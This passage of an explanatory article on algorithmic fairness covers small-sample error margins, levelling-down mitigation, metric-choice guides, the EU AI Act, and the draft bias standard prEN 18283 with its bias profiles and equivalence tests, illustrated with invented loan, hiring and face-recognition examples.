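Often the organisation never had the information. One automated-hiring team in Holstein's study built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Other teams tried using demographic figures for whole regions or organisations, but these can mislead too. If only a school's gifted pupils use a product, for example, the school's overall make-up is a poor guide to the product's users. Of the respondents asked about this problem, 70% said tools for auditing without individual records would be very or extremely useful.

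Even with complete records, the numbers soon become small. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 borrowers who repaid, and 5% of them belong to an ethnic minority. Half of those 500 are women, and a fifth of the women are over 60. The false positive rate for older minority women then depends on 50 people. If the model flags ten of them, the rate is 20%, with an approximate 95% margin of error of

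1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If the rate for other borrowers is 15%, the bank cannot tell whether the model treats older minority women better than everyone else or wrongly flags them twice as often. With 5,000 people, the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

The engineer also has to hold back some records for testing, because a model usually looks better on the records it learned from. If 15 of the 50 women are in the test set, one more wrong flag raises the measured rate by almost seven points. Even if the model would flag the same ten women however the engineer divided the data, the measured rate would be 7% or less, or 33% or more, in about a quarter of random splits.

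Retraining the model on each split adds variation, so a mitigation method that seems to narrow the gap by five points may have had no effect. To guard against one lucky split, the engineer should repeat the whole process on many splits and report the range of results, but every split reuses the same 50 people. Repeating the process also cannot show how the model will treat a different set of applicants, as Amsterdam discovered when its reweighted model went into live use. Pooling several years of records would reduce the margin of error if lending conditions had stayed much the same.

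### Equality that makes people worse off

Mitigation can also close a gap by levelling down, as it did in some of the tests of Meta's advert system. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticised this practice in 2023. In the invented example below, 1,000 good borrowers from Group A and 200 from Group B apply for loans, and the engineer can equalise their false positive rates in two ways.

| | Original model | Refuse more of Group A | Accept more of Group B |
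|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, Group A | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Good borrowers refused, Group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Refusing more of Group A denies loans to another 100 people who would have repaid, and no applicant gains. Accepting more of Group B gives loans to 20 more good borrowers, although the bank will probably also lend to some people who default. A metric that measures only the gap gives both changes a perfect score.

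Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes this point more generally in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She says there are "a billion ways" to make an algorithm select equal numbers of men and women, and they may not fit the reason for wanting equality.

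A simple safeguard is to publish each group's rates before and after mitigation and to require a justification if any group loses. Some losses are justified because another group benefits. If the bank has a fixed sum to lend, for example, more loans for Group B mean fewer for Group A. It may also be right to end an unfair privilege, such as easy approval for friends of the staff, even if nobody else gets a loan as a result.

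### Guides for choosing a definition

An engineer can use a decision tree to choose a metric by answering a few questions. The first might be whether the recorded outcome is reliable. If it isn't, the engineer compares selection rates. If it is, the next question might be whether a flag brings help or harm. The engineer then compares true positive rates if it helps and false positive rates if it harms. This method is quick, but the second question is hard to answer for loans, because approval helps a borrower who can repay and harms one who cannot. A tree this short also would not have led Amsterdam to its false positive share, because the city was concerned about how much needless investigation each community suffered.

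Requirements templates list what a usable instruction has to contain. Boufaied and colleagues cite a requirement that loan applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Taken literally, this would stop the bank from considering income. A more usable version might require that, among borrowers who repaid, the share flagged differ between women and men by at most three percentage points. It would also require the risk team to check this every quarter on loans at least two years old, and the head of lending to decide whether to suspend the model if the gap is larger. An engineer can carry this out and an auditor can check it, though nothing in the template justifies choosing three points instead of five.

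*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) offers a common notation for such definitions. A metamodel is a general model from which people can build specific ones. This one describes a situation by its agents, the resources they may receive, the attributes of both, and an outcome, which lists who receives what. A fairness measure then scores each outcome from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

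In their loan example, applicants A, B and C belong to one demographic group and D, E and F to another. B, C, E and F have an attribute essential for getting a loan. Lending to A, B, E and F satisfies group fairness, because two of the three applicants in each group get a loan. But it fails their test of individual fairness, because B gets a loan and C, who also has the attribute, does not. Lending to B, C, E and F would pass both tests. With both definitions in one notation, an engineer can search for an outcome that passes both tests before concluding that the definitions conflict.

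Mendez and Kampik's software, Tiles, builds definitions from small blocks. To test for equality, for example, one block lists the agents, another adds up what each receives, and a third checks whether the totals match. The software can check that the blocks fit together, but not that the definition expresses what its author meant. In an example based on COMPAS, they measure how strongly wrongful flags correlate with group membership. The result is 0 when the two are unrelated, although 0 means "unfair" in the rest of their framework. They present this as a measure of equalised odds, but it also leaves out false negatives.

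Lee's context-conscious approach proposes that lenders compare several models, from simple to complex, on two trade-offs, rather than prescribing a metric. One trade-off is between the overall benefit and the harm to disadvantaged groups. In an invented example, a simple scorecard approves 6,000 applicants, 600 of them from a minority. A more complex model finds more good borrowers and approves 6,500, but only 540 from the minority. The bank's managers would have to decide whether 500 more loans overall justify 60 fewer for minority applicants.

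The other trade-off is between accuracy and interpretability. Lee would judge each input by how clearly it relates to repayment and how closely it tracks a protected characteristic. A borrower's debt relative to income is obviously connected to default, whereas browsing history is not. She suggests stricter scrutiny for essential products such as mortgages than for premium credit cards. She also develops methods for designing, testing and monitoring models in her Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*.

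This approach gives managers more useful information than a single score. Its weakness is that the lender chooses the model that suits its own values and tolerance for risk, while the applicants it refuses suffer much of the harm.

There is little evidence that any of these guides changes what engineers do. Lee illustrated her proposal with diagrams and did not test it on a lender's data. Mendez and Kampik used toy examples and left studies with real users to future work. The clearest evidence comes from Deng's sessions, where the toolkits' examples led people to change what they were predicting. Questions about harm and proxies may therefore have more effect in the example code that engineers copy than in a separate guide. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same loan task with different example code and comparing what each group checks.

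### Who has the authority to choose

Engineers often make these choices by default. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who interpreted fairness requirements, nine participants named technical or domain experts, seven named cross-functional teams, and only four named managers. One participant said they would meet a delivery deadline and tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. In Holstein's study, many interviewees worked on fairness on their own initiative and without reward.

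An engineer can calculate how many good borrowers each version of the model would refuse, but usually cannot commit the bank to more defaults or hire staff to review borderline applications. Someone responsible for lending policy can do both, so that person should choose the metric and the tolerance and approve the result. They need advice, and the Dutch institute recommends a team with at least a legal expert, a domain expert and a data scientist. This minimum includes no applicants, so the bank would have to seek their views separately.

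Managers may also have to ask for fairness work before it happens. In Deng's survey, 22 of 24 respondents said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

The person who signs off should also decide who will monitor the model. Loans can take years to go bad, so the bank cannot recalculate the false positive rate straight away, but it can track approval rates and changes in who applies from the first month. Research offers limited help, since only nine of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo classified deal with maintenance, and Konstantinov calls long-term guarantees of fairness an open problem. An engineer who notices a widening gap therefore needs the authority to pause the model or quick access to someone who has it.

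## The draft European standard on bias and a required procedure for choosing

Companies that sell AI systems for hiring, lending, education or welfare in the European Union will soon be legally required to check them for bias. A draft European standard, prEN 18283, sets out how they can do this. It requires a company to choose a fairness metric for each risk, justify it and fix a limit before testing, but it names no single metric as correct. Engineers now often make these decisions by default.

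### The AI Act's rules on bias

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in these four areas. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine possible sources of bias in their data and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain biases. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport) quotes a further requirement that the data be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups whom the system will assess. Engineers often cannot compare groups without sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. As adopted in 2024, the article also let providers process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

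These rules do not specify how large a gap between groups is too large, or which gap to measure. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer find that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals, which explain its purpose, but does not require any system to be fair. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text omits it. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content for fairness to come from harmonised standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

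A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European Commission requests to support an EU law. For the AI Act, it sent this request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission explained the next steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only after citation does a system that conforms to the standard have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

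Providers may ignore the standard and show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, calls harmonised standards the easiest path because companies that use them do not have to interpret the law themselves. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so an employer whose screening tool conforms to the standard can still lose a discrimination case under equality law.

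CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the delay as one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules when it amended the Act in 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, but the one on bias is still a draft.

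### What goes into a bias profile

CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18283 for public comment in October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the draft's scope as the assessment and treatment of bias in AI systems. That includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. This wording leaves much of the definition of bias to companies. DIN's publisher sells the draft, and the outline below is based on Napolitano's published description in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

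The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability, religion and age. It then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and sets the tolerance for error before testing. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

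Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs for accounting jobs and recommends whom to interview. Part of its bias profile might look like this:

| Risk | Metric | Limit fixed before testing | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses qualified women because they have had career breaks | True positive rates of women and men | Gap below 5 percentage points | The harm is losing an interview that the applicant's qualifications merit |
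| The tool copies past recruiters who marked older applicants down | Impact ratio for each age group | At least 0.9 | The record of who was qualified may itself be biased |
| The tool reacts to names that suggest an ethnic minority | Share of recommendations that change when only the name changes | At most 1 point more than when the same CV is run twice | A name has no bearing on accounting |

The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once, as the theorems from the COMPAS dispute imply. The right metric also depends on whether past recruiters judged candidates fairly, so a provider cannot justify its choice without investigating how the records came about.

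Fixing the limit in advance prevents a common abuse. A company that tests first can calculate ten metrics, pick one that makes its tool look fair, and then justify the choice. Under the draft, it would have to commit itself before it knew the results, though it could still choose a generous limit.

### Making the provider prove the gap is small

Napolitano reports that the draft's tests require evidence that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming it acceptable until someone proves otherwise. The usual significance test assumes there is no disparity and rarely detects one in a small sample, so a company benefits from testing on few people.

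One way to reverse the burden is an equivalence test, which a tool passes only if the data make a gap larger than the limit unlikely. If t₁ and t₂ are the true positive rates of men and women, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of qualified people tested, the CV tool passes its first test against women's disadvantage when

(t₁ − t₂) + 1.645 × √[t₁(1−t₁)/n₁ + t₂(1−t₂)/n₂] < 0.05.

With the factor 1.645, a tool whose true gap is 5 points has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing. To rule out an equally large disadvantage for men, the provider repeats the test with the groups swapped.

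Suppose the company tests the tool on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, and it recommends 160 of the men (80%) and 156 of the women (78%). The gap is 2 points, which a conventional test would not find significant. But the margin in the formula is 6.7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 8.7 points, and the tool fails. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin falls to 2.1 points and the tool passes.

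A strict burden of proof is hard to meet for small groups. Even if the measured gap were zero and both rates were 80%, the company would need about 350 qualified people in each group to pass. If its data include only 40 qualified blind applicants, the margin of error on their rate alone is about 10 points. The company could collect more data, justify a wider limit or warn employers that it has not shown the tool to be fair to blind applicants. Any of these is better than reporting that it found no problem, although a company in a hurry will be tempted to widen the limit. With a limit of 15 points, the tool would have passed with the original 400 people.

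The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. In the invented case, the provider would have to check whom the tool recommends, but not who then gets an interview. If employers disregard recommended applicants with gaps in their CVs, women could lose interviews even though the tool passed every required test.

The lighter rule is practical because a provider may sell to hundreds of employers and cannot see whom they hire. The employers can, but Mittelstadt notes that the Act places much lower obligations on deployers. This division can miss problems that appear in live use. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, passed the city's main tests, but the disparities reversed once it was in use. A standard could require the provider to give every deployer a simple method for counting outcomes by group, and to review the counts deployers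 send back.

### Thresholds that European law leaves to judges

The draft's flexibility has some support in European equality law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that this law depends too much on context to be turned into a fixed test. They focus on indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. To decide whether this has happened, a court has to choose whom to compare, which evidence to accept and how large a disadvantage is enough. The European Court of Justice has not answered these questions in general terms, and national judges settle them case by case.

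A British case, Seymour-Smith, illustrates the uncertainty over thresholds. Employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. In 1999 the European Court said these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but it left the decision to the British courts and added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted. The next year a majority of the House of Lords held that the persistent gap required justification, but accepted the government's reasons for the two-year requirement. The American four-fifths rule would not have flagged the 1985 gap, because the ratio of the two percentages is 0.89.

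The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the threshold. A woman the CV tool rejects could be compared with the men who applied for the same job, with everyone the employer has screened that year, or with all accountants in the region, including those discouraged from applying by the wording of the advert. The provider can calculate a gap for each comparison, but the calculations do not show which one is legally relevant.

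Wachter and colleagues still see a use for statistics, because judges, regulators and companies need a common starting point, but they think a company should not be able to treat a passing score as a legal verdict. On this view, the draft is right not to prescribe one metric for every system, but the limits in a bias profile are the provider's own and do not bind a court. But few disputes reach a judge, so in practice the provider's choice will often be the only one made.

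### Conditional demographic disparity

The starting point that Wachter and colleagues propose is conditional demographic disparity. It builds on a simpler measure, demographic disparity (DD), which is a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. The conditional version sorts people into categories that may legitimately explain the difference, calculates DD in each, and takes an average weighted by size:

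CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of people in category i and n the total.

In this invented example, a university admits students to two courses:

| | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women among those rejected | Women among those admitted | DD for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Engineering | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 300 (67%) | 37.5% | 16.7% | 20.8 points |
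| Both courses | 100 of 400 (25%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 62.5% | 31.25% | 31.25 points |

Women are heavily over-represented among the rejected overall, partly because most women applied for history, which admits few people of either sex. The two courses have 400 applicants each, so the conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is the simple average of 0 for history and 20.8 for engineering, or 10.4 points. Conditioning on the course removes two thirds of the overall gap, and the remaining third comes entirely from engineering. A court could then ask the university to explain how it selects engineering students.

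The formula does not determine whether the course is a legitimate explanation. If the university gave history few places because it thought subjects popular with women were less important, conditioning on the course would hide the discrimination. Someone who also conditioned on entrance test results might remove the remaining gap, but would then have to defend the test. Wachter and colleagues want judges to decide questions like these.

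The average can also hide opposite biases. Suppose history instead admitted 75 of its 300 women and 5 of its 100 men. Its DD would be −23.4 points and the university's CDD about −1.3, close to perfect equality, although each course favours a different sex. Anyone who reports CDD should therefore publish the figure for each category too. The pooled hiring ratios had the same weakness. DD can also be low for a small group that is treated very unequally. If a university rejects half of all applicants, including every member of a minority that makes up 2% of applicants, DD is only 4 points.

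Amazon included the measure, which came from legal scholarship, in SageMaker Clarify, its commercial toolkit for checking data and models for bias. Engineers can now calculate it without writing their own code. But they still have to choose which categories to condition on, and no toolkit can determine whether a court would accept them.

### Face recognition systems that pass one metric and fail another

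Disagreement between metrics is a particular problem for certification, where a buyer expects one verdict. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners on why no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems. A system makes a false match when it treats two people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise someone as themselves. The invented figures below show how the verdict can depend on whether the certifier compares the groups' error rates by subtraction or by division.

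| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, Group A | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| False match rate, Group B | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| False non-match rate, Group A | 2% | 1% |
| False non-match rate, Group B | 2% | 3% |
| Average difference between groups | 0.045 points | 1 point |
| Average ratio, higher rate divided by lower | 5.5 | 2 |

System X is fairer when measured by the differences, and System Y is fairer when measured by the ratios. Both calculations are correct. False matches are rare, so they have little effect on the differences, but their rarity does not reduce their effect on the ratios.

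How the system will be used gives a reason to prefer one. If police search a database of faces, a false match can lead them to question an innocent person, and System X exposes Group B to ten times the risk. If claimants use face recognition to log in to a benefits account, a false non-match can cut them off from their money, and System Y makes this error three times as often for Group B. A certifier could set separate limits for the two errors in each use, which would be more informative than either average.

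The draft's procedure would improve on choosing a metric after the results are known, but it would not make the two products comparable. The maker of System X could commit to differences and the maker of System Y to ratios, and both could pass. For a buyer comparing their certificates, it would be better if a standard for that use fixed the metric. prEN 18283 covers AI systems in general, so it may have to leave this to more specialised standards.

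### What a common standard adds

Providers could still make their results comparable under a general standard. If every bias profile included the four basic counts for each group (true and false positives, true and false negatives), a regulator could calculate any of the standard group metrics for two competing tools, whichever metrics their providers had chosen. This would take little extra work, because a provider that can calculate true and false positive rates already has the counts. The test populations could still differ, so each profile would also have to describe the population used.

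Standards also bring in expertise that legislators lack. Davis and Schmidt point out that lawmakers can keep the Act general and let more agile organisations work out the details as technology changes. Companies gain legal certainty, and experts can draw on international work. According to Davis and Schmidt, the existing international specification on unwanted bias, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2024, largely avoids the contested question of what bias is and how to treat it. The new draft requires a provider to commit to an answer.

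The strongest argument for the draft is that it would give auditors something to check, including the date on which a company wrote down its limit. Mittelstadt expects harmonised standards to determine what statistical evidence providers must keep, which would help the public bodies that investigate discrimination. Few practitioners in Boufaied's interviews used an explicit fairness metric, so even a mediocre written definition would often be an improvement.

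### Companies that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Napolitano objects that systems for employment, credit, education and welfare mostly need no external audit before use, and that a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk. Mittelstadt agrees that self-assessment is weaker than assessment by a third party or regulator. A standard could reduce outside scrutiny of certain biometric systems. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an outside body to assess these systems unless the provider fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, in which case it may assess itself.

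The people a system assesses will not normally see its bias profile. They have some rights to transparency and explanation, but Napolitano notes that they cannot find out in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, what biases it found or how much error it considers acceptable. An applicant whom the CV tool rejects would not know whether its maker had allowed a gap of 5 points or 15.

European cases have so far depended on outsiders to start them. Global Witness's tests led to the Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job adverts. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Meta compared its system to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. A bias profile would require a company with such a system to state and justify that reasoning before anyone complained, but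 if only the authorities can read the profile, they will have to challenge it themselves.

Some of them will have the power to do so. Mittelstadt explains that Article 77 gives equality bodies and other rights authorities named by their governments access to a provider's documentation when they need it for their work. If the documents are insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, to arrange tests. The bias profile would make this safeguard more useful, but it would still depend on an equality body having a reason to look at one tool among many and staff who can understand it.

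New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor and a public summary, but prescribes a single ratio and sets no limit. The European draft requires providers to give reasons and set a limit, but not to publish them, and usually no outside auditor will check them. A provider could publish its metrics, limits and results without revealing how its model works, which would answer much of the objection about secrecy. New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish also needs active enforcement.

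### The standing of the standards committee

Unelected experts on JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, write the standard, which may influence how companies treat millions of job applicants and borrowers. Davis and Schmidt, like other commentators, describe a dilemma. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to resolve moral questions itself, but if it waits for everyone with an interest to agree, it may never finish. The draft partly avoids this dilemma by letting providers choose the metric and limit, but a company has even less claim than the committee to decide how much unfairness the public should accept.

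Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was neither transparent nor balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that these were significant issues because the standards are part of EU law and could affect fundamental rights.

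The Commission had already told the Ombudsman in February that it monitors the work closely but does not draft the standards. Its officials attend meetings as non-voting observers. The Commission argued that the EU court ruling requiring access to harmonised standards applies only to those already cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. It also defended industry's central role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

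That last argument is sound for questions such as how to calculate a margin of error. It is much weaker for deciding which people deserve protection from which mistakes, because an accountant with a career break may know as much about that as a software company. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check because the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others are.

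Non-industry groups are also represented, including trade unions, consumer organisations and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for standards work of all kinds. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the Commission acknowledges that groups outside industry struggle with the length and cost of the process.

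The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she supported the campaigners on openness, encouraging the Commission to press those organisations for more transparency and making a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

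The kidney task force also kept its deliberations confidential, but it published the options it had considered, the criteria it used and the values behind them. JTC 21 could do the same for the choices that affect people's rights, such as the decision to recommend outcome testing rather than require it, without publishing every expert's remarks.

The Commission will also have to decide whether a standard that leaves so much to providers is precise enough to cite. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A justified choice of metric need not be arbitrary, and another laboratory could repeat the CV tool's test once the limit was fixed. But the limit would seem arbitrary if one provider could allow a gap of 5 points and another 15 for the same job, with no rule for judging their reasons. The final standard could state what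 evidence a justification must contain and set a maximum gap for common uses, which a provider could exceed only with an outside reviewer's approval.
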